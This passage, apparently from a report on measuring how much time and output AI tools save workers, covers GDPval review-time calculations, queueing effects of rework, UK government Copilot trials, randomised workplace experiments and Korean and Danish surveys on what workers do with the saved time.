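| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Among the four models, the faster a model ran, the less time it would have saved an expert once checking and redrafting were counted. GPT-4o was the fastest, but an expert who kept asking it for new drafts would have taken more than twice as long as one working alone.

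Review time also limits the speed-up. If every GPT-5 draft were perfect but an expert still reviewed each one, the work would take 113.5 minutes, a speed-up of about 3.6. Lijo therefore puts the true speed-up for this way of working between 1.12 and 3.6, depending on how much work a failed draft takes to repair.

The 1.12 speed-up may be too low. When other experts reviewed drafts that had lost the comparison, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. They considered most of the rest usable, and some better than the expert's version. Redoing only the bad and catastrophic drafts would give a speed-up of about 2.2, though some of the delivered work would be weaker than the expert's own.

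The calculation leaves out some work that would change the ceiling. GDPval supplies full instructions for each task. If writing them took half an hour, the ceiling would fall to 2.8. But organisations also review human work, and adding 109 minutes for that to the expert's time would raise the ceiling to 4.5. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error, so it can't give an extra error rate.

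Newer models do much better on these tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that the model won or tied 70.9% of comparisons and worked at more than 11 times an expert's speed, again not counting review. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported wins or ties in 84.9%. If the expert's time and the review time have not changed since 2025, and the expert does something else while the model runs, the single-draft formula gives a speed-up of about 1.8 for GPT‑5.2 and 2.4 for GPT‑5.5. A model that never failed would reach 3.7. With GPT‑5.5, review takes up nearly two-thirds of the remaining time, so faster checking could now save more time than better drafts.

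These figures are rough, since people may take longer to check a more elaborate document or less time to check the work of a model they trust. Some recent results can't be used in the formula. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, scores the newer GPT-6 Astra in Elo points on its own version of GDPval. Elo scores rank models against one another but don't give the share of drafts that an expert would accept.

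Averages like these can also hide tasks on which AI slows people down. Zeinali and colleagues note that an expert can take longer with AI than without it on individual GDPval tasks.

All these figures are for clearly specified work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GDPval's tasks are relatively self-contained, so high scores don't mean a model could do a whole job. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that GPT-5 did worse when they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length and it had to infer the rest.

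### Better work in the same time

Measuring only time can also miss a benefit. *AI and the future of work*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a pilot trial in which the institute randomly assigned 500 people recruited online to work with or without an early-2025 language model. The four tasks needed no specialist knowledge. AI graders scored the results, and the researchers checked these graders against human graders on a sample.

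On average, people with AI scored 25% higher. The difference in time taken was not statistically significant. Points per minute (the score divided by the time taken) were 61% higher with AI.

| Task | Score | Time | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Drafting technical specifications | +23% | no significant change | no significant change |
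| Organising and planning work | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |
| Interpreting information for others | no significant change | −42% | +102% |

A study that measured only time would have found a benefit on one task out of four and no clear benefit overall. It would have missed the improvement in the quality of monitoring and drafting work.

The 61% rise in points per minute combines a fairly clear gain in quality with an uncertain gain in speed. If the score rose by 25% and points per minute by 61%, time must have fallen by roughly 22%, because 1.25 ÷ 1.61 is 0.78. The trial was too small to tell a fall of that size from chance, so the lack of a statistically significant time result doesn't mean that AI saved no time.

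Points per minute also treats ten points in five minutes as equal to twenty points in ten. The researchers state this assumption, but it is often wrong. Suppose someone without AI earns 40 points in her first ten minutes and another 10 in the next ten. If she stops halfway, her measured productivity rises 60%, from 2.5 to 4 points a minute, even though her work is worse. If a polished AI draft encourages people to stop early, part of a gain in points per minute could arise the same way.

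The last few points of a quality score may be the most valuable. A safety report that covers nine of ten required checks might score 90%, but nobody can use it until someone does the tenth. It would be better to compare how long each group takes to reach the same standard, or how good each group's work is after a fixed time.

Comparing work at the same standard also gives a way to estimate the value of better quality. Suppose matching the quality that people reach with AI would take 15 extra minutes by hand. For an employer who needs that quality, AI saves those 15 minutes. An employer who could have paid for the extra time before but chose not to presumably values the improvement at less than 15 minutes' pay.

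### When errors come back as rework

In many offices, the public cares about how long a case waits, and waits can grow longer even as the average case takes less time to handle. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a mathematical model of a team that handles cases one at a time as they arrive.

In their example, a case takes one hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, the team spends half an hour reviewing each draft. In 15% of cases, the team misses an error and later has to do rework, which takes about 2.3 hours on average. The average time per case with AI is 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.3, or about 0.85 hours, a saving of 15%.

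The average wait before the team starts on a case is

(cases per hour × average of the squared case time) ÷ (2 × share of time the team is free)

The formula squares the case time because a long case delays each person behind it for longer, and more people arrive during it. The average squared time is 1.10 by hand and 1.63 with AI, so the occasional long repairs raise this average more than the many short reviews lower it.

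| Cases arriving per hour | Average wait by hand | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 105 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 0.90 | 297 minutes | 187 minutes |

AI lengthens the wait when the team has time to spare and shortens it when the team is nearly overloaded. At half load, the shorter handling time almost exactly offsets the longer wait, so a customer would get an answer after about 93 minutes with or without AI. In this example, rework cancels the benefit to the customer. Repairs that are less frequent but take longer could do more harm.

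The model also predicts that busy reviewers will check less. Time spent on one draft delays every other case, so it makes sense for them to let more drafts through unread. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, riskier drafts become more common and add to the congestion. The minimum risk of error at which a reviewer checks a draft then rises from about 11% to 33%, even though more of the drafts need checking.

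These numbers are illustrative assumptions. To find out whether it has this problem, an organisation needs to record the total staff time spent on each case, including later repairs, across every department that works on it. If another department handled the rework in the example, the first team would log half an hour per case and report a saving of 50%, while the organisation as a whole saved 15%.

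### Costs passed to colleagues

There is little direct evidence on how much work poor AI output creates for other people. METR's early-2025 trial recorded how long developers spent fixing their code after a reviewer had commented on it. In Lijo's reanalysis, this came to 14.9 minutes per issue with AI allowed and 9.7 without. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.6 minutes less to 12.1 minutes more, so the difference could be due to chance. These figures also leave out the reviewers' time, which is the part that falls on colleagues. Bartolucci and Vivo cite research in organisations which found that AI speeds up the early stages of work but adds work to later ones.

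GDPval's figures illustrate how much work can move from one person to another. Suppose an employee forwards GPT-5's draft without reading it. By her own timesheet, she has saved 99% of the 404 minutes the task would otherwise take. Her colleague then spends 109 minutes reviewing the draft and redoes the task if the draft is bad or catastrophic, which happens about 18% of the time, so the colleague spends roughly 180 minutes on average. The organisation still saves a little over half of the original time, but none of the saving goes to the colleague.

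Estimates of these costs can be as unreliable as estimates of time saved. An organisation can ask staff how often they receive poor AI-generated work, sometimes called "workslop", and how long they spend dealing with it. If 300 of its 1,000 staff each report one case a month, and each case takes two hours to deal with, the cost at £30 an hour is £216,000 a year.

That figure depends on people accurately remembering the time spent and guessing whether a colleague used AI. It also counts every bad document as a cost of AI, although people wrote bad documents before. If each case really takes one hour, and 60% of the documents would have been just as poor without AI, the extra cost is £43,200. The survey estimate could also be too low, because it misses errors that nobody has noticed yet.

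Subtracting such a figure from an estimate of time saved can count the same minutes twice. If the time with AI already includes a manager's checking, it shouldn't be subtracted again as time lost by colleagues.

A trial could measure these costs by randomly assigning whole teams to work with or without the tool and recording the hours of everyone who handles their work, including reviewers and other departments. Both groups would produce some bad work, so only the difference between them would be due to AI. The trial would have to run long enough for people to discover errors, which could take a year for a contract or a set of accounts.

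## Extending a trial's result to other workers and later tools

A trial's result describes only the people who took part and the tool they used, even when the trial times the work properly and counts the checking and the errors. An organisation that buys the tool wants to know how it will affect the rest of its staff, and it usually gets a newer version than the one in the trial.

### What random assignment secures

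Suppose an insurer with 2,000 staff asks for volunteers, gets 200, and randomly chooses 100 of them to receive an AI assistant. After three months, the people with the assistant settle 22 claims a day and the other volunteers settle 20. Unless the difference is due to chance, the insurer can credit the extra two claims to the assistant.

The insurer used a lottery to decide which of the 200 volunteers got the assistant, which is random assignment. Because the participants volunteered, the insurer still has to guess what the other 1,800 staff would gain. To find out, it would have to draw the 200 participants by lot from the whole workforce, which is random sampling.

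Random assignment also can't make a poor measurement accurate. If the 100 people with the assistant estimate their own time savings, the people without it can't be asked the same question, so comparing the groups can't correct errors in those estimates. Random assignment also no longer ensures a fair comparison once people drop out or withhold tasks because of the tool, as they did in METR's second trial.

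### Being offered a tool and using it

Some people who get a licence never use it. The offer effect is the average result for everyone who was offered the tool, compared with similar people who weren't. (Statisticians call it the intention-to-treat effect.) The user effect is the average result for the people who use the tool because of the offer. If the offer makes no difference to people who ignore it, then

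offer effect = user effect × (share using the tool with the offer − share using it without)

Suppose an employer of 1,000 people tests an assistant on a random sample of its staff. Of those with a licence, 40% use it, and nobody else has access. Staff with a licence save an average of 12 minutes a day, so the users among them save 12 ÷ 0.4, or 30 minutes. The employer now buys licences for everyone. With 225 working days a year and an hour valued at £30, there are four ways to work out the total:

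| Calculation | Hours a year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 staff × 12 minutes | 45,000 | £1.35 million |
| 400 users × 30 minutes | 45,000 | £1.35 million |
| 1,000 staff × 30 minutes | 112,500 | £3.4 million |
| 400 users × 12 minutes | 18,000 | £0.54 million |

Only the top two calculations are right. Multiplying the user effect by headcount overstates the value by a factor of 2.5, and multiplying the offer effect by the number of users understates it by the same factor.

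The employer can't reach £3.4 million by ordering everyone to use the assistant either, unless the 600 people who ignored it would gain as much as the 400 who chose it. Many of the 600 probably ignored it because it did little for their work.

Free tools complicate the comparison. If 70% of people with a licence use an assistant and 20% of people without one use a similar free tool, offering a licence has changed the behaviour of only half the staff. An average difference of 10 minutes between the groups then implies an average effect of 20 minutes for that half.

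The best-known British figure, 26 minutes saved a day, is close to a user effect, because it comes from a Government Digital Service survey in which only 2% of respondents had not used Copilot. Across the trial, about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If they saved nothing, the average saving per licence was about 21 minutes a day, and the £2.9 million in this report's opening example falls to £2.4 million. Even 21 minutes is probably too high, because licence holders counted as active if they used Copilot once in 30 days, whereas 82% of survey respondents used it at least several times a week.

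### Three trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Across three British government trials, the headline figure for the time it saves fell from one trial to the next, and the trial designs look stronger each time.

The cross-government trial ran from October to December 2024 and had no control group. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared users with colleagues who had no licence. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, randomly allocated licences in the third phase of its trial, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, a short summary of the results.

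| | Cross-government | Work and Pensions | HMRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 3,549 | 3,000 |
| Who got them | Staff in 12 organisations | Volunteers and people nominated by colleagues | Staff picked at random across roles |
| Source of the time figure | Users' estimates of time saved | Survey answers from users and non-users | Participants' estimates, adjusted for uneven use and for who answered |
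| Headline saving | 26 minutes a day | 19 minutes a day | About 60 minutes a week |
| Minutes a day | 26 | 19, but per task | About 12 |

All three figures are self-reported. Random allocation gave HMRC a more representative group of staff, but they still had to guess how long their work would have taken without Copilot.

The 19 minutes in the bottom row measures something different from the other two figures, so the table doesn't show estimates getting closer to the true saving as the methods improve.

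The Department for Work and Pensions asked about eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information, and estimated the time saved on each. The estimates ranged from 9 minutes a day on meeting notes to 26 on searching, and the 19 minutes is their average. Together they add up to 155 minutes, a third of a working day. That total is hard to believe, and it also conflicts with the users' own answers. When asked directly how much time Copilot saved them, only 30% said more than an hour a day. Some of the tasks overlap, so the same half-hour of reading could be counted under both "searching" and "summarising". The evaluation also describes its measure as time spent on the tasks in one place and as time saved in another.

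The answers to the direct question are easier to compare with the cross-government survey. A further 33% of the department's users reported saving 30 to 60 minutes a day, 27% less than 30 minutes, and about 10% nothing. The Government Digital Service calculated its cross-government average of 26 minutes by taking the midpoint of each time band and counting anything over an hour as 60 minutes. The same method gives an average of about 37 minutes for the department's users.

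Adding a comparison group didn't settle the size of the saving either. The department's unadjusted estimate was 10 minutes per task. It stayed between 10 and 12 minutes when the analysts adjusted for grade, age, job and health, but rose to 19 when they also adjusted for people's interest in AI.

Adjusting for how keen staff were on Copilot can raise the estimated time saving. Suppose keen staff spend 60 minutes on a task without Copilot and other staff spend 45. If all the Copilot users are keen and now take 40 minutes, the plain comparison shows a saving of 5 minutes when the true saving is 20. The department thought something similar had happened, and it had chosen the adjusted analysis before it collected the data. But nearly half of the 19 minutes depends on this adjustment, and the department asked people how interested they had been in Copilot only after they had used it for months.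 Someone who found the tool useful might remember being keener than they were, which could make the adjustment misleading.

HMRC's lower figure could come entirely from counting people whom the cross-government survey missed. That survey had 7,115 responses from 20,000 licence holders. If the people who didn't respond saved about 4 minutes a day on average, the average for all licence holders was 12 minutes, the same as HMRC's. Nobody knows how much time they saved, but people who rarely use a tool have little reason to answer a survey about it.

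Differences in tool version are a less likely explanation. The first two trials overlapped, and both departments also took part in the cross-government trial. If HMRC's later phase used a better version, that should have raised its figure. Differences between staff may matter more. The Department for Work and Pensions gave licences only to central office staff, not to those in its Jobcentres, while HMRC covered a range of roles.

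HMRC's figure is the best of the three to multiply by headcount because it comes from randomly selected staff and accounts for people who hardly use the tool. With it, the estimated value for 1,000 staff would be £1.35 million instead of £2.9 million. HMRC seems to have used a similar figure in its own plans. Horton (2025), in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*, reported projected savings of two million hours a year, based on a pilot, as the department prepared to increase its licences from 32,000 to 50,000. Spread over 50,000 people, that is 40 hours each, closer to the 45 hours from saving an hour a week for 45 working weeks than to the 97.5 hours from saving 26 minutes a day.

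A fourth trial shows why self-reports need checking against actual work. The Department for Business and Trade (2025) gave out 1,000 Copilot licences. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported that the department's evaluation found small time savings on most uses, with the largest on writing, but that scheduling took longer with Copilot than without it. The Department for Work and Pensions had estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings. The business department also found no evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive, which the other three trials did not measure.

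### Experiments that measure output

Some workplace studies avoid guesswork by counting what people produce or using times recorded by software. The customer-support study below is one of the most widely cited, though it is not a randomised trial.

| Workers | How some got the tool first | Main result | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,172 customer-support agents | Staggered rollout | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Assistant built on GPT-3, 2020–21 |
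| 4,867 software developers | Random assignment | 26% more completed tasks among users | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 |
| 238 doctors | Random assignment | 9.5% less time per note with one tool, no clear change with another | Two note-taking tools, late 2024 |

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a company whose support agents answer customers by text chat. An AI assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The study compared agents who already had the assistant with those still waiting for it. This comparison is weaker than one based on a lottery because managers may have chosen who went first, but the study followed the same agents before and after they got the assistant.

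Output rose by 15%, although the time per chat fell by only about 9%. Agents handle several chats at once, so shorter chats let them take on more. In this case, calculating the gain from minutes saved would have underestimated it. Less skilled agents gained about twice the average, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. A company with mostly experienced agents should therefore expect a gain of less than 15%.

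*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. Each company randomly chose which developers could use GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested the next few lines of code. The researchers counted completed pull requests.

The 26% increase in output is an estimate for developers who used the tool. Many who were offered it didn't use it, so the researchers scaled up the difference between the group offered the tool and the group that wasn't. If 60% of a company's developers use the tool, the same result implies about 16% more output across all its developers. The 95% confidence interval for the 26% estimate runs from about 6% to 46%. It is this wide, even with nearly 5,000 people in the trial, because developers' output varies so much from week to week.

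The note-taking tools listen to a consultation and draft the medical record. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to spend two months using one of two such tools or working as usual. Electronic record systems log how long a note is open, so nobody had to estimate the time spent. The 9.5% reduction in note-writing time would save about half a minute on a five-minute note.

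That figure measures the effect of offering doctors the tool, and the doctors with this tool used it in only about 30% of visits. If all the savings came from those visits, the time per note in them fell by roughly a third. But doctors could choose when to turn the tool on, so a hospital can't assume the same saving in every visit. Afshar and colleagues (2025) ran a trial at the University of Wisconsin that gave a different tool to 66 clinicians in random order, and also found that it reduced documentation time.

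These results are more trustworthy than the Copilot figures, but they cover narrower work. Much of what a civil servant produces is harder to count than resolved chats, pull requests or medical notes, which is partly why the government trials relied on surveys.

### From the people in the trial to everyone else

**Volunteers.** People who ask for a tool usually expect to benefit from it, so a trial with many volunteers can overstate the average saving across the workforce. The Department for Business and Trade filled about 70% of its trial places with volunteers and the rest with randomly selected staff, which makes it possible to correct for this. Suppose the volunteers in such a trial save 30 minutes a day and the others save 10, giving a trial average of 24 minutes. If only 20% of the whole workforce would have volunteered, the workforce average is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10, or 14 minutes.

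The correction is impossible when everyone in the trial is a volunteer. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Methodological limitations* acknowledges that participants in the Australian government's Copilot trial nominated themselves. Their mix of jobs and grades also differed from that of the wider public service. The same weighting can fix a mismatch in jobs if the trial includes enough people in each. Britain's cross-government survey had only 14 responses from the most junior grade, which is too few to draw conclusions about that grade.

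**Chosen occupations.** Employers often test AI where they expect it to work best. *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) reports that coding assistants saved an average of 56 minutes a day in a British trial with more than 1,000 technical staff. That is more than double the figure for Copilot, though both are self-reported and the tools differ. Applying the 56 minutes to prison officers would be an obvious mistake, but less obvious versions of it are common. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) describes an expansion that followed a trial in which 30,000 people reported saving 43 minutes a day. At least 94% of the staff getting Copilot had not been in the trial.

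A three-month trial is long enough for the excitement to wear off but may be too short for people to reorganise their work. In the cross-government trial, the share of licence holders using Copilot fell only slightly, from 83% to about 80%. Use within Outlook fell more, ending about 10% below its peak. But many participants described a learning curve and thought they would gain more with practice. The customer-support agents' gains grew over their first few months and then held steady, so a short trial doesn't always overstate the benefit.

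**Effects on colleagues.** A trial assumes that giving the tool to some workers doesn't affect the comparison group. Suppose twenty support agents share 400 chats a day, 20 each, and ten of them get an assistant. Those ten now handle 22 chats each, leaving 18 for each of the others. The trial shows a gain of 22%, but the company still handles 400 chats a day. A trial can also understate the benefit. A Copilot user at the Department for Work and Pensions said that they used the tool instead of asking colleagues for help, which had probably saved their colleagues time too. If those colleagues were in the comparison group, the evaluation would have missed that benefit.

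Assigning whole teams or offices solves most of this problem, though it needs a larger trial. The insurer with 200 volunteers in 20 teams would have only 20 units to compare.

A company that sells or has just bought an AI tool has little reason to publicise a disappointing trial. Suppose many companies test a tool that really raises output by 5%, and each result has a standard error of 5 percentage points, meaning that chance alone often shifts it by about that much. If companies publish only results that are clearly above zero, they will publish about one in six. Those results will average 12% to 13%, two and a half times the true effect, even if every company reports its own trial honestly.

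This is a reason to give more weight to large trials and to those whose organisers promised to publish whatever they found. METR and the Department for Business and Trade have published unflattering results, but without a register of all the trials that started, it's hard to know how many others went unpublished.

### When the tool has improved since the trial

Most of these problems make a trial's result overstate the gains to expect elsewhere, but its age usually makes it understate the gains from newer tools. The Department for Work and Pensions finished its trial in March 2025 and published the evaluation ten months later. The customer-support assistant used a model that predates ChatGPT. The developers in the three-company study had a tool that completed lines of code, while today's coding agents can take on whole tasks.

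The Remote Labor Index gives a sense of how much has changed. It measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects, which clients had paid people to do, is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, about sixteen times as much.

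The sixteenfold rise in the index doesn't show how much time savings have grown. The index measures agents working alone, while most workplace trials test people working with an assistant. A nearly finished project scores zero even if a professional could complete it in an hour, and a successful one gets full credit no matter how long the client takes to check it.

To see roughly how the score might relate to time, suppose that, as in the GDPval calculation, a professional checks each attempt and redoes the failures. If a project takes 20 hours by hand and checking takes 3, the average saving is the success rate × 20 hours, minus 3 hours:

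| Success rate | Average saving per project |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | −2.5 hours |
| 15% | 0 |
| 41.3% | 5.3 hours |

Trying the agent would have wasted time at the 2025 success rate, but at the 2026 rate it saves about a quarter of the professional's time. A 2025 trial could have correctly found that agents slowed people down on such projects and still be a poor guide a year later. METR's coding trials provide tentative evidence of such a change. AI slowed developers down in the first trial and may have saved time for those who returned for the second.

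Better models don't raise every part of an earlier trial's estimate. They can't save more time on a task than it takes, and they save none for people who don't use them. Among HMRC's non-users, 46% cited concerns about security and data privacy, which a more capable model may not ease. The alternatives to a paid tool also improve. In April 2025, just after its trial ended, the Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot, so a new paid licence there now has to be compared with the free tool.

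An organisation can update an old result by separating the parts that change quickly from those that don't. Suppose a 2024 trial found that staff spent 60 minutes a day on emails and meeting notes and that an assistant saved them 12 minutes. The 60 minutes probably still holds, but the 20% saving is out of date. If a small new trial finds that the current tool halves the time spent on these tasks, the saving rises to 30 minutes. If the tool can now also save 20% of the 90 minutes that staff spend on spreadsheets, that adds 18 minutes, for a total of 48. The old trial could not have shown the 18 minutes, because its assistant couldn't work on spreadsheets. Both savings apply only to staff who use the new tool, so the organisation still has to multiply them by the share of staff who do.

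## Finding out what workers do with the saved time

Once an organisation knows how much time its staff save, it still has to find out where that time goes. Suppose 50 benefits officers work 40 hours a week each, or 2,000 hours in all, and an AI assistant saves them 5%, or 100 hours. Those hours might go to the following uses:

| Destination | Hours a week | Extra useful output? |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same work, such as deciding more claims | 30 | Yes |
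| Other useful tasks, such as phoning claimants | 20 | Yes |
| New work that AI creates, such as writing rules for its use | 10 | No |
| Rest at work | 20 | No |
| Going home earlier | 5 | No |
| Gaps too short to use | 15 | No |

The table excludes time spent prompting the assistant and checking its drafts because a properly measured time saving already subtracts it. If the officers forgot to subtract this time when estimating their savings, part of the 100 hours also goes to prompting and checking.

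Pass-through is the share of the saved time that becomes additional useful output. Here it is 50 hours out of 100, or 50%. The gain in output is then

output gain = time saved × pass-through × relative productivity of the new use

The last term, relative productivity, compares the value of an hour of the new use with that of an average hour of work before AI. Suppose the extra claims and phone calls are worth 80% as much per hour, because the officers were already dealing with the most pressing cases. The output gain is then 5% × 0.5 × 0.8, or 2%. Multiplying all 100 hours by the officers' pay would give a figure two and a half times as large, although the officers do benefit from resting and finishing early. Relative productivity can also be above 1, for example if a doctor uses time saved on typing to see more patients.

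Pass-through tends to be high when the next piece of work is already waiting. The customer-support agents described earlier finished each chat about 9% sooner and resolved 15% more issues an hour. A policy adviser who finishes a briefing early, however, may have nobody waiting for the next one.

### A survey of time and output in South Korea

Researchers who survey workers about AI often ask how much time they save but not how much more they produce. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh asked 5,512 workers about both in May and June 2025. Workers reported how AI had changed the weekly hours they spent on each of their main tasks. They also reported their current volume of output, taking their output before AI as 100.

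The 37.4% of workers who had used AI for work in the previous week saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, the average saving was 1.4%. About half of the users saved almost nothing, while a minority reported savings of more than 20%.

The correlation between the time workers saved and the increase in output they reported was 0.008, which is practically zero. If workers had turned the saved time into output, those who saved the most should also have reported the largest increases. Suh and Oh conclude that workers use the saved time mainly for leisure on the job.

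The Bank's earlier account of the same survey was more optimistic. Asia Business Daily's *51.8% of Korean Workers Have Used Generative AI for Work* reported a potential productivity gain of up to 1.0%, which assumes that workers turn all the time they save into output. Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch* describes the Bank's follow-up of June 2026, which kept the 1.0% as a potential gain but stressed that output had not risen with time saved. South Korea's GDP grew by 3.9% between late 2022 and mid-2025, and the Bank estimated that it could have grown by 4.9% if all the saved time had gone into production.

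### Testing the leisure explanation

A correlation of 0.008 is weaker evidence of zero pass-through than it looks. Workers estimated both figures themselves, and random errors in either one push the correlation towards zero. Judging by the study's margins of error, the answers about output also varied about six or seven times as much as the answers about time. With that much variation, the correlation would be only about 0.15 even if every worker turned all the saved time into output.

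A better test is how much extra output goes with each additional 1% of time saved. With complete pass-through, it would be about 1%. Suh and Oh estimate 0.000%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.32% to 0.32%. Errors in the reported time savings also shrink this estimate. If half of the variation in reported savings is error, a true value of 1% would appear as 0.5%, which is still outside the interval. More than two-thirds of the variation would have to be error for the data to fit complete pass-through. Partial pass-through fits more easily, since a true value of up to about 0.64% would be consistent with the interval if half of the variation is error.

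The wording of the questions may be a bigger problem. Suppose two clerks each spend ten hours a week writing 50 letters, and AI cuts the time per letter by 20%. One clerk still writes 50 letters and finishes in eight hours, so he reports two hours saved and no change in output. The other uses all her saved time to write more letters and produces 62 or 63 in ten hours, so she reports no change in hours and about 25% more output. The clerk who reports saving more time produced less. If many people answered this way, the survey could find no correlation between time saved and output even if AI had greatly increased output.

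The opposite error could occur if workers who are enthusiastic about the tool exaggerate both the time saved and the extra output, which would create a correlation where there is none.

Suh and Oh also have more direct evidence of leisure. They asked people how many hours they spent at work and how many they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. Among users, the share of time at work spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about 31 minutes in a 40-hour week. That is roughly a third of the 91 minutes saved. The survey therefore supports the view that workers take some of the saved time as leisure, but not that they take most of it.

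Using the tools may also have offset some of the gain. More than a third of users (36.1%) said their output had fallen, and 40% of those said this was because they were not used to AI. The 36.1% figure is surprisingly high, and some of these users may have misunderstood the question or left out work that the AI did for them.

According to Asia Business Daily, the Bank did find productivity gains among the self-employed, professionals and people who used AI intensively. The self-employed have a reason to turn saved time into output, because they keep the income. If this pattern holds up, errors in the answers can't fully explain the missing output, since those errors should affect the self-employed too.

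### Danish workers and their pay records

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Of those who used chatbots, 85% said they spent the saved time on other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took extra breaks or leisure.

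The 85% is a share of people, not a pass-through rate, so somebody who saves an hour and spends ten minutes of it on another task counts in full. Workers may also be reluctant to tell a survey that they take longer breaks. The Korean study partly avoided this problem by calculating leisure from two questions about hours.

AI also created new work. About 8% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, rising to about 17% where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them or offered training. Some of these tasks produce something new, such as marketing copy. But 35% of the new AI-related work was reviewing AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26% was fitting the tools into the workplace. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work because of AI, much of it monitoring and responding to students' use of it. Surveying only users about their time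 would miss this extra work.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* also links the survey to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch. Chatbot users earned more than similar colleagues, but they had done so before chatbots existed. After the launch, their earnings and recorded hours changed no differently from those of non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

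The result for hours suggests that few people used their savings to shorten their official working week. The result for earnings is harder to interpret, because pay isn't the same as output. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3%. If all of that became output and employers passed half of the gain on in wages, pay would rise by 1.5%, which is too small an increase for the study to rule out. The average result is therefore consistent with workers turning all of the saved time into output or none of it.

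Humlum and Vestergaard also found no detectable effect on the earnings of people who reported saving more than an hour a day. An hour is at least an eighth of a working day, so if it all became output and half of the gain reached their wages, their pay should have risen by 6% or more. These workers may have overestimated their savings, used the time for something less valuable, or produced more without being paid for it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because company accounts were available only up to 2022.

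*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, describes another weakness of comparing users with non-users. People may adopt AI because their jobs are already changing, in which case they would have taken on some of their new tasks anyway.

### What changed when workers got Copilot

Random assignment deals with that weakness. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, ran an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, giving a randomly chosen group Microsoft 365 Copilot for six months. In the second half, the 80% of that group who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email, or 1.6 fewer hours per person offered the tool. They also worked less outside regular hours. Time in meetings didn't change, and the researchers detected no shift in the amount or mix of tasks.

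A worker can answer her email faster on her own, but she can't shorten a weekly meeting unless the other attendees agree. Giving individuals an AI tool may therefore save them time on their own tasks without changing the team's routines.

The drop in evening and weekend work shows that some of the saved time became free time. This is compatible with the Danish result, because official records of hours often omit unpaid work by salaried employees, such as answering email in the evening.

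In a one-week diary, staff at the Department for Business and Trade estimated that Copilot saved 1.3 hours on each document they drafted and 0.8 hours on each research summary, after subtracting time spent on outputs they didn't use and on work they did only because they had Copilot. The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and scored the results out of five.

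| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one slow typist could change a whole row. But the slides show why it matters what happens next, because the eight minutes saved can't become extra output if someone then has to spend them correcting the slides.

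Interviewed staff said they used the saved time for policy work, training or a lunchtime walk. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in productivity, though the department asked only six of them. The department found no robust evidence of higher productivity, but it had collected little data on the subject because productivity was "not a key aim of the evaluation". It also had no measurements from before the pilot. The result is therefore a poor basis for claiming either that Copilot failed to raise productivity or that the saved hours increased it.

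An organisation could randomly assign teams to work with or without the tool and count the work each group finishes. If the teams with the tool save 5% of their time and complete 2% more work of the same quality, dividing 2 by 5 gives 0.4. This is pass-through multiplied by relative productivity, so the organisation can use it in the formula without estimating the two separately. Asking staff how they spend the saved time would still help to explain the result.

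### Longer and more intense work

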